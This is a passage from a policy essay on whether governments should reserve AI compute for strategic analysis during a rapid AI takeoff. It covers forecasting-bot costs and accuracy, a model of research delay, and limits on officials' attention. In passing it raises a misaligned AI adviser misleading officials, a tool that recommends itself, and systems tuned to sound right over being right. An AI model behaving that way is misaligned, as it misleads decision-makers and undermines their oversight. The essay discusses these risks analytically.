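
This example is less persuasive because experts already knew many of these things. Researchers had long expected a pandemic, and people who understood vaccines well were more likely to believe that developers could produce one quickly. Governments had this advice, or could have had it, but often did not act on it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, similarly objected that politics is about power as well as understanding and that people often distrust sources with good track records.

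Shulman replies that AI advice would be easier to act on than expert advice is now. Everyone could see what a trusted system recommended, so politicians would have an excuse if they followed it and things went wrong, and would look worse if they ignored it. Leaders also want to succeed. An AI adviser could have shown President Trump that a faster vaccine would improve his chances of re-election, and pointed out each delay in the process. Shulman thinks the political effect could be enormous even if only 5 percent of voters took honest AI assessments seriously.

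Better AI analysis helps only where a leader's interests match the public's. Wiblin pointed out that Trump's opponents could have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that the tactic would horrify much of the public, and that it succeeds when voters blame the wrong people, which honest AI could help them avoid. But politicians would have to lose votes for ignoring the advice, and that requires the public to trust the same systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that officials could already listen to impartial experts but instead choose advisers largely for acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. So better analysis would probably help most when leaders want an answer they don't have, such as how likely a new model is to escape its developer's control, and less when they already have an answer they dislike.

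### Whether the analysis can come first

When AI is improving quickly, a delay of a few months can mean working with a much less capable system. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could therefore change the order in which abilities arrive, so that AI could help reduce a risk before it became able to create that risk.

Good strategic analysis may not arrive early. Shulman explains that AI can learn to play Go from millions of games, but there has been only one history of the world economy. A forecasting system can learn from what happened to a million workers, because their lives are largely independent, but it has far fewer examples of recessions. Training it on the 2008 recession also teaches it something about unemployment and health in those years, so developers can no longer use questions about them as a fair test.

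Finnveden describes how training AI systems to forecast gets harder as the events get further away. For tomorrow's news, the systems can write large numbers of practice questions and check the answers a day later. For events one to twelve months away, there are fewer results, but developers can still learn which kinds of reasoning work well. For events more than a year away, there would be no results to train on, so the systems would have to rely on human judgement and lessons from shorter forecasts. Many decisions that are hard to reverse depend on forecasts more than a year ahead.

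Finnveden proposes starting the groundwork early. If developers trained a model only on old data, researchers could test which methods of long-range forecasting had worked in the past. They would need to know the date of each piece of training data, which has proved surprisingly hard to determine, and the developer would have to commit to this approach before starting a large training run. The groundwork could take years of human effort but needs little compute now. It would not produce good forecasts by itself, but without it analysts would have to learn their methods during the takeoff.

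### Why not wait for aligned superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, think that almost all this preparation is unnecessary and that alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its developers never intended, will take control and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one will solve the remaining problems far better than anyone could today.

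MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster, or in preparing now for technologies that will probably come late in a takeoff, such as advanced nanotechnology. But they argue that other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a politician or company leader could use less advanced AI to seize power. Such people would already have some power, so this should be easier than AI taking over alone and could happen sooner.

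Other opportunities would disappear during the takeoff. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reached superintelligence would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to make the deal. Almost everyone in a democracy might now support strict limits on any one person's control of advanced AI, but support would fall among people who realized they could gain that control.

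Some work also takes human time, no matter how capable the AI is. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty, elected leaders serve for years, and officials need time to learn enough to understand the advice they get. In the United States and Britain, civil servants in sensitive areas cannot easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could change their rules on access before a takeoff.

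These are good reasons not to leave everything to superintelligence, but they support preparation in general more strongly than a reserve of compute. Governments need very few chips to change procurement rules or train officials. They would need a large supply of AI labor mainly after AI became good enough to advise on the hardest problems and before events had settled them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful then. If that period lasted only weeks, a government that waited until it started to ask for chips might get them too late.

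The waiting objection also raises the problem that a misaligned AI adviser could mislead people, which better timing does not solve. This is one reason others want alignment research to come first. Finnveden agrees that misalignment is a reason to trust AI advice less. But he thinks people may have good reason to trust models at one level of ability while worrying about more capable ones, or to trust answers they can check piece by piece.

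### Whether it would come unprompted

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build the most profitable applications soon after they become possible, while applications that are less profitable or harder to envision could come many months or even years late. Shulman gives a reason to expect forecasting to be in the profitable group. An AI system that writes software has to predict whether the software will work, so much of forecasting skill comes with general ability. This suggests that models will be able to do the analysis, but whether anyone will run them on public questions during a takeoff depends on what racing developers would gain or lose by it.

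### From support to a fixed share

None of these writers specifies a share of compute to set aside. Shulman speaks of making the "necessary investments" so that AI for finding the truth keeps up with other applications. In August 2024, Finnveden wanted AI companies and governments to see how useful AI advice could be, so that they would begin to invest in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build advisory tools and want officials to be able to use them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want company leaders and governments to invest compute in important applications, but their recommendations give percentages only for people. They think around 30 percent of those working to prevent existential catastrophe should now be speeding up useful AI tools, and perhaps more than half later.

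Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden come closest to arguing for committing compute early. They think anyone who devotes enough compute will be able to build strong tools quickly, and that investing before such tools become "trivially cheap" may be crucial. But they only ask people to "build appetite" among AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments.

The same text contains one of the better arguments against treating compute as the whole problem. Two years earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say, weak models were the main thing holding back tools for forecasting and analysis. By 2026 it was more often that nobody had put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over that effort, they expect three other bottlenecks to matter more:

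- **Compute.** Developers would need it to run AI systems that design the tools, to test them, and perhaps to train specialised models.
- **Adoption and trust.** Good tools do nothing if the people who make decisions don't use them. People tend to trust what others already use, so a mediocre early tool could keep its place after better ones appeared, especially if it recommended itself.
- **Ground truth.** To improve a tool, its builders need some way to tell good answers from bad ones. They can score a forecast when the event happens, but it is much harder to tell whether a philosophical argument has clarified a question or merely satisfied its readers.

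A reserve would directly address only the shortage of compute. Where nobody can tell good answers from bad ones, more compute could make matters worse, because the builders might produce a tool that is extremely good at sounding right.

Ground truth is mostly available for forecasting, so extra compute should help a lot, but Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting. Investors may be less interested in philosophy, but compute would also help less there. The best case for a reserve is therefore for work between these two, such as threat assessment and comparing policies, where analysts can check many of their claims but few private customers would pay for the result. None of the texts makes this narrower case in full.

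The bottlenecks also affect the size of a reserve. A reserve that had to build the analysts' tools as well as run the analysts would need compute for experiments too, and a government that had asked only for specialised inference chips might have the wrong chips for that work.

There are still good reasons to agree on something in advance. Finnveden argues that people will accept a method of analysis more readily while they don't know which side it will favour, and that an institution needs time to build a reputation. He points to the Congressional Budget Office as a success. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that it had made credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. An AI agency would need a similar record before a takeoff if people were to rely on it during one. This supports starting a small agency now and agreeing on how it would get more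 compute later, but it doesn't indicate how much compute it should get.

### If the advice is to stop

Good analysts might conclude that developers should slow or stop the research running on the rest of their chips. Finnveden's idea of unforced errors suggests one way this could happen. If powerful people underestimate the danger of an AI takeover, accurate advice would raise their estimates, and some of them might then want to stop. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI negotiators could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing that they would all prefer, such as agreeing to go slowly enough to be confident that AI is safe.

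Shulman thinks that a pause would do more good late, when AI can speed up its own improvement and the evidence of danger is clear, and that a voluntary pause too early could use up the chance of a later one. He says it could matter enormously whether people have two months or two years for some of the work of making AI safe. If he is right, anyone who wants a pause has to forecast the right time to call it, and a reserve of analysts could work on that forecast as the takeoff approached.

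The analysts could also recommend against a halt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow the fastest period of a takeoff, one of which is to begin the takeoff sooner. More of the easy software gains would already be used up, so the peak would be slower and there would be more time to benefit from AI advice. People who support a reserve because they want a halt therefore can't be sure the analysts will recommend one.

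That uncertainty might make a reserve easier to agree on, because people who want to race and people who want to stop could accept the same analysts while neither side knew the answer. After the first clear recommendation, the side that disliked it would have a reason to call the analysts unreliable. If a developer's own model recommended carrying on, officials would also doubt it, as they would doubt ChatGPT's advice on regulating OpenAI. They would have more reason to believe a recommendation to stop, since it would go against the company's interests.

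Lending chips to the reserve would reduce the developer's research effort only slightly, but if a government then followed the analysts' advice to halt, the developer would lose all of it for as long as the halt lasted.

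## The case that analysis is too cheap to need a reserve

Some people who expect a takeoff think nobody needs to agree in advance to reserve chips for strategic analysis, because it needs so few of them. Governments, companies and citizens could buy analysis at ordinary prices, and their orders would barely affect a developer. They are right only if cheap analysis is also good and AI research uses far more compute than analysis does.

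### What a forecast costs

The best price data come from tournaments that the forecasting website Metaculus runs for AI forecasters, or bots. Metaculus surveyed the builders of the bots in its autumn 2025 tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the 15 best bots cost about $1.40 per question and the lower-ranked prize winners about $0.50. Prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 times for the other bots.

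Commercial services charge a little more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system used several agents, cited 212 sources and answered 7 percent, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system from the start-up Preseen answered 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster, someone with one of the best forecasting records, said 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. For $20,000, a government could buy 2,500 forecasts at $8 each.

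In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says that an AI system can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. He has an interest in the company's success, but his examples are specific. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the election board's files.

Building a good forecasting bot also takes few resources. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and in the autumn 2025 survey development time had almost no correlation with scores. Governments have already begun to buy AI forecasting services. Mantic, a British start-up, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of its sector might develop, according to The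 Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Policy memos have no standard price, but the cost of running an AI agent continuously gives a rough idea of the expense. The creator of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month for 100 coding agents. That is about $13,000 per agent per month, or about $3,000 in a cheaper configuration, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. At those rates, 300 analyst agents would cost between $11 million and $47 million a year. Analyst agents may use more or less computation than coding agents, so the range is only a guide.

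### How good the cheap forecasts are

Until recently, AI forecasts were clearly worse than the best human ones. Metaculus compares a team of leading bots with a team of professional forecasters (Pros) on the same questions, using a scale on which zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was no longer statistically significant. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won the others by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

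In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest for humans and AIs, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A single Cup is weak evidence of skill, because it has only about fifty questions and luck matters a great deal. One of Preseen's bots was in the top ten in spring but 40th partway through the summer.

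Results on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. The institute announced in July that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The superforecasters' median score still ranked first, at 69.3, but several AI systems were within its confidence interval, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod sells AI forecasts and one of those systems is its own, but it acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the institute last surveyed its human panel in 2024, on different questions.

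AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people at forecasting events that happen within a few months. But governments more often need to know what would happen *if* they adopted a policy. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believe the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

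Questions about AI policy can be harder still. The same blogger asked how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch estimated 1 percent and Preseen 2.2 percent. He supports such a treaty and decided that the systems are not good at this kind of question, though he admitted that this looked bad in an article about other people's refusal to trust them. He may well be right about the systems, but no one could check soon. So a government can already buy answers to its hardest questions for a few dollars, but it does not yet know how far to trust them.

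### What research uses by comparison

AI research uses far more compute than any of these forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Those daily amounts would pay for 75 and 875 of FutureSearch's forecasts, respectively.

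Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the figure was close to zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that it jumped in late July because staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, which means it grows by one percent in about ten hours.

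In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That is about 25 hours, or the equivalent of one agent running around the clock for each researcher on a working day. A government running 300 analyst agents continuously would use as much agent labor as about 290 of those researchers. If a developer kept 30,000 research agents running at once, the government's 300 would be equal to one percent of that number.

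Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory in the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Three hundred agents is less than a hundred-thousandth of the low end of the frontier-model range. However, the estimate covers every owner's chips and leaves none for training or experiments.

Such counts also depend heavily on how one defines an agent's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives a main estimate in the tens of millions for OpenAI alone. An alternative method, which assumes a worker needs as much computation as a human brain, gave about 100,000, roughly 500 times fewer.

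One percent of a developer's agents also uses much less than one percent of its compute. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, AI researchers use only 6 percent of the leading company's compute, so assigning one percent of them to analysis would take 0.06 percent of the total. Even if progress depends only on the chips that run AI researchers and their experiments, the analysts would use about 0.15 percent of those chips.

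### The cost in time

A simple model converts a share of chips into a delay. Let A be the quality of the developer's algorithms, C its fixed stock of compute, and s the share that goes to analysis. Progress then follows:

dA/dt = ((1 − s)C)^k × g(A)

The exponent k, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the pace of progress depends on compute. Doubling the compute doubles the pace if k = 1 and raises it by 41 percent if k = ½. The function g(A) covers every way current algorithms affect further progress, such as better AI researchers or a shortage of easy ideas. It can have any shape, provided it stays above zero.

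To find the time T that the developer needs to get from one level of A to another, put everything that depends on A on one side and add up the time spent at each level:

T(s) = 1/((1 − s)^k × C^k) × ∫ dA/g(A)

The integral is the same with or without a reserve, so it cancels out when one divides the two times:

T(s)/T(0) = 1/(1 − s)^k

The reserve therefore delays every future level of A by the same percentage. For progress that would otherwise take a year, the delays are:

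| Share for analysis | Delay if k = 1 | Delay if k = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| 1% | 3.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 5% | 19 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 41 days | 20 days |

Setting aside one percent of the chips for analysis therefore adds at most about one percent to the time AI research takes, which is less than four days in a year and less than one day in a three-month takeoff.

If AI systems do all the research, Whitfill and Wu's model fits this form, with their λ as k, and the percentage delay does not depend on how easily labor can replace experiments. If human researchers still do part of the work, the delay is shorter, because the reserve does not reduce their number.

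### Where the formula fails

Developers add chips over time, which shortens the delay from a reserve. If a developer's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for the world's AI compute, a one percent reserve would delay it by about 2.4 days at k = 1 instead of 3.7. The developer would make up the lost work faster because it would have more chips by the end of the year.

The limit of 1 on k is also an assumption. Research could have increasing returns to compute, for example if agents benefit from one another's results, or if an important experiment needs a very large block of chips. At k = 2, a one percent reserve would delay a year of research by 7.4 days. That is still a short delay, so a small reserve need not slow research much even if k exceeds 1.

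The formula also assumes that reserved chips would otherwise have contributed to research, and OpenAI's experience supports this. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and over the following week the chips for training runs and experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. An increase in chips for other models offset about 85 percent of that fall. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when it limits one use. A developer would therefore have other uses for the chips it lent, though it would probably give up its least valuable work first.

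More seriously, measuring the delay in days may understate what a racing developer loses. At the 2,000-fold pace that AI research reaches in Dean's scenario, a delay of 3.7 days would equal about 20 years of ordinary research. A developer that believed the scenario would not consider that a small loss. The argument that a reserve sacrifices little is therefore most convincing to people who expect a modest acceleration, and they have the least need for one.

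### Why better analysis may not be cheap

An answer is cheap to buy partly because other people have paid to build the system that produces it. Forethought's researchers expect compute to become a bottleneck for building such systems. Whether it does depends on the cost of testing and training, and on how much analysts gain by thinking longer.

Start-ups improve their forecasters by giving them snapshots of old data and asking them about events that have since happened. They can then change the instructions and rerun the same questions to see whether the forecasts improve. A run of 10,000 questions at $8 each would cost $80,000, and AI researchers could propose new versions continuously.

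These tests are reliable only if the model does not already know what happened. Telling it to pretend not to know fails. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in accuracy scores when models tried this. Finnveden's idea of training a model only on old data would avoid the problem, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Models also get worse at forecasting as their knowledge ages, so a reserve would have to keep moving to newer models.

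Training a specialised forecaster need not cost that much. Mantic took a model with publicly available parameters and trained it further on questions with known answers. In tests on past questions, it did as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller specialised model could also make forecasts cheaper to produce. But no one has shown how well Mantic's model does on new questions, and the method would be hard to apply to policy advice, where there are few clear answers to train on.

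More inference could also keep improving answers. Bots that spent more did better in the autumn 2025 tournament, although their makers may have been more skilled. The spring results suggest that the gains soon run out. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but larger teams did worse, partly because the extra bots were weaker. The test therefore doesn't show what ten times as much compute would do for the best bot. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Jean-Stanislas Denain finds that extra inference often improves results more efficiently than extra training, if the model can do the task at all. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly, but governments might not be satisfied with last year's level if their rivals had something better.

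The cost of analysis therefore depends heavily on how far forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue, in a passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, that people are already close to the limit for predicting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. If so, a modest amount of compute would achieve nearly all the possible accuracy. If forecasts keep improving well beyond human ability, as they would on the current trend, there may be no obvious point at which a government should stop spending more on them. Astral Codex Ten expects to have a good idea of which is true within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

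### A low and a high case

The difference between buying answers and building the best possible analysts can be put into rough numbers. Anthropic's compute bill was close to $40 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The two cases below suppose that Anthropic alone supplies all the compute and cuts its other uses in proportion:

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Running the analysis | 1,000 forecasts a day at $8 each, and 300 agents at $3,000 a month | 1,000 officials, each using $7,000 a day for 250 days |
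| Testing better tools | None | 20 versions a day, each on 10,000 past questions at $8 |
| Training specialised models | None | $500 million |
| Cost per year | $14 million | $2.8 billion |
| Share of Anthropic's compute bill | 0.03% | 7% |
| Delay over a year if k = 1 | 3 hours | 28 days |
| Delay over a year if k = ½ | 1.5 hours | 14 days |

The quantities are invented, but the prices come from current services. In the high case, each official uses as much inference as a heavy user among OpenAI's researchers, and the training budget matches Epoch's estimate of what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024. If all the chips came from Anthropic's research, the shares and delays would be about 50% larger. But customer prices include the seller's profit, so the true amounts of compute are probably smaller, and several developers could split the work.

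Analysis could use more compute than the high case assumes, since AI researchers could design and test analytical tools on almost any number of chips. The high case is also not unusual for a safety measure. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much inference compute as the work being monitored.

The price of compute could also rise. The world's capacity to run AI models is more than tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, but demand appears to be growing much faster. Even if prices rose a hundredfold during a takeoff, the low case would cost about $1.4 billion a year, which a large government could afford if developers were still willing to sell.

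A one percent reserve at Anthropic would be worth about $400 million a year. That would pay for the low case almost 30 times over but cover only a seventh of the high one. A government that wants good forecasts and a few hundred AI analysts can buy them without a reserve, as long as it can get access to the best models. The case for setting compute aside is much stronger if the government also wants to develop better analysts than it can buy.

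## The case that human attention is the real limit

At today's prices for coding agents, a government could run 300 AI analysts for as little as $11 million a year. Some people think its officials would run out of time to read the results long before it ran out of money. If they are right, a reserve of compute would produce more analysis when officials already have more than they can take in.

### Information consumes attention

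Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the classic version of the argument in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), which asked how companies and government agencies should work when information is plentiful. The blog Conversable Economist (2015) reproduces his illustration. His neighbours bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and soon there were many rabbits and not enough lettuce. Information uses up its recipients' attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

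Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes another of Simon's examples. A foreign office found that its teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the other readers could keep up with the extra dispatches.

A large staff of AI analysts could cause the same problem. An official who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute takes in 30,000 words. If 300 agents each write one 3,000-word memo a day, they produce 900,000 words, thirty times as much. In those two hours, the official could read either ten full memos or 100-word summaries of all 300.

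Those two hours cover only the reading. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's talk, pointed out that a person who pays attention to something also has to interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result.

Simon concluded that a computer or a new office saves other people's attention only if it takes in more of the information they would otherwise have received than it sends out. The blog post *Information and Attention* quotes his advice to designers to start with how much information a system can keep away from everyone else. By that standard, 300 agents would help a great deal if they read everything and wrote one good memo between them, but would make matters worse if they wrote 300 memos.

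### Where AI output already outruns review

The best measurements come from software companies, where developers submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and estimated the general trend from colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

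The 564 developers with enough months of data averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The main estimate by He and colleagues of the gain from using AI is more cautious, at 1.46 times.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment, so careful reading did not keep up with the load. Human reviewers looked at 89 percent of pull requests before the surge and 68 percent after it, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19 to 84 percent.

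The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer. But that measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study a much larger sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180 percent more batches of changes, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at the later stages,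 such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the apps' total use. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. The CES function that economists use for chips and researchers shows what this could mean for a government. Suppose that good decisions need both analysis and attention, with equal weight on each:

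| Analysis | Attention | Value of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.52 |

Doubling the analysis gives most of the gain possible from analysis alone. After that, only more attention helps. The table illustrates the argument and does not predict how a government would fare, because the equal weights are invented and the elasticity comes from software. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields.

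Policy advice is harder to review than code because a reviewer can run a program to see whether it works, and a company can usually reverse a bad change, but nobody can test a treaty that way. It is easier to review in that officials don't have to approve every memo, and they lose nothing by ignoring 290 of them if the other ten are the right ones. The finding most likely to carry over is that the amount of careful human review stayed about constant while everything around it grew, so the hard part for officials would be choosing what to review.

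### Intelligence analysts with AI tools

There is less evidence from government work, but it includes a randomised experiment. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants to brief a military leader on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Everyone had the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were irrelevant. Some participants also had an AI tool that searched the articles, summarised them and picked out names, places and dates. Under time pressure, the AI users wrote better assessments, and their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were closer to those of experts.

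AI can help people get more from an hour of attention, which counts against the strictest version of the view. But the study had only 30 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the AI users were no more confident in their sources than the others. The tool's summaries were also a third to a half as long as the original texts, so the 900,000 words would still come to at least 300,000, or ten days' reading for one official. Models can write much shorter summaries, but the reader then sees less of the material behind them. When Nitzl and colleagues tried other settings, the model added too much information from its training data that was not in the articles.

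In a journal article published by the CIA (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns that analysts short of time may accept AI text uncritically. Their superiors then have to judge reasoning that came partly from a machine. Pfaff argues this rather than testing it, though it fits what happened to code review.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA expects to have "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year, and its deputy director says people will still make the important decisions. As the agency uses more AI, those people will have more to read.

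### Filtering, cross-checking and debate

The obvious reply is that AI labor can do much of the reading too. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes models that take in raw data continuously while analysts choose questions and judge sources. A reader commenting on a newsletter post by Forethought argues that most of the work of finding out what is true consists of tracing where claims came from and collecting the best arguments for and against them. AI could greatly increase how much of this clerical work gets done. Simon would probably have approved of agents that filter and check, because they take in far more information than they send out.

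Officials cannot see what a filter has left out unless they read it. Suppose a filter passes ten of the 300 memos to an official each day and wrongly rejects five that mattered. If the official also reads two randomly chosen memos from the 290 rejected, the chance of finding one of the five is about 3 percent. At that rate, the official would need 20 working days to have an even chance of catching a single mistake. Six auditors who each read ten rejected memos a day would have a 69 percent daily chance of catching at least one. So people can check a filter, but they need to spend several times as many hours on it as the official spends reading.

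Using more than one filter would help. Deutsch told Simon that organisations need some redundancy so that a single bottleneck cannot remove relevant information. If two filters each miss one important memo in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same memos, in which case the second adds nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which treats people's capacity to verify AI's work as the main limit on economic growth, argues more generally that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. For a similar reason, Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgement. Models from different developers may still share some blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text.

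AI could also argue both sides of a question and leave the official to judge the debate. Judging is less work than doing the research, but this approach works only if the official can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. Martin Shubik, an economist who also discussed Simon's talk, observed that it is easy to swindle people with financial details and footnotes they don't understand.

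Experiments suggest that AI explanations are an unreliable safeguard. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion when it agreed with their first choice. Among people new to AI, written explanations led to as much misplaced trust as justified trust, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. An experiment on hiring decisions gives its main result in its title, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). For example, an official who knows that a foreign minister is bluffing might give that knowledge too little weight after reading a long, orderly chain of AI reasoning.

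### Delegating decisions

Officials could save more attention by letting AI systems make some decisions themselves. Governments already delegate a great deal. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating observation and interpretation to a service because they can't attend another country's cabinet meetings themselves.

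The software company in He and colleagues' study went further and, late in the period, began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval with no person involved. It could do this because it handles thousands of changes and can reverse the bad ones.

An official who wants to be 95 percent sure that a system is wrong less than once in a hundred decisions has to check about 300 of its decisions and find no mistakes. That is practical for sorting incoming reports or answering routine requests for information, and every task that officials delegate leaves them more time for the rest. But no government will ever make 300 decisions about whether to halt a takeoff. The most important decisions are rare and hard to reverse, so nobody can build up the record that would justify delegating them. Success with routine cases would be weak evidence that a system can handle these decisions,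 because routine cases lack the features that make them hard.

### Buying time

Officials could postpone a decision if they need more time to read. Simon's father advised, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A fast talker can present arguments more quickly than a listener can refute them, but the listener often finds the flaw by the next day. Deutsch also favoured slowing down when the information is inconclusive.

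A delay of five working days would let one official read 150,000 more words, or 50 memos. That is a lot for one question, as long as the agents stop writing and the official does no other work. If the 300 agents keep writing, they will produce another 1,500 memos in the same week.

During a takeoff, the situation would also change while the official read. If AI research were running at ten times its ordinary pace, a week's delay would allow ten weeks' worth of ordinary progress, and memos about last week's models could already be out of date. Someone would also have to judge whether the decision could safely wait. If the AI analysts made that judgement, the official would be relying on the advice that the delay was meant to let people check. Delay therefore works best for decisions whose timing the government controls, such as signing a treaty or approving a new data centre, and worst when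 a developer is about to act.

### A smaller reserve, spent differently

None of these writers discusses a reserve of compute, so what follows from the view is an inference. If attention is the limit, the size of the reserve should depend on how much the decision-makers can read and how much work goes into each memo they get:

agents needed = readers × memos each reads per day × agent-days of work per memo

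Suppose 50 senior people make the important decisions, and each reads ten memos a day that none of the others read. If each memo takes ten agent-days, one for writing and nine for choosing the question, tracing the sources, checking the claims and arguing the opposite case, the memos would require 5,000 agents. At $3,000 per agent per month, that is about $180 million a year, or about 0.45 percent of Anthropic's recent compute bill, less than half of a one percent reserve. The total would be lower in practice because the 50 people would read many of the same memos.

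Limited human attention doesn't directly limit compute use, though. Agents could spend a hundred days on each memo instead of ten, and the bill would then be 4.5 percent of Anthropic's. The view that attention is the real limit supports a small reserve only if extra work soon stops improving the memo. In the forecasting tournaments, large teams of bots did no better than small ones, which is weak evidence that it does.

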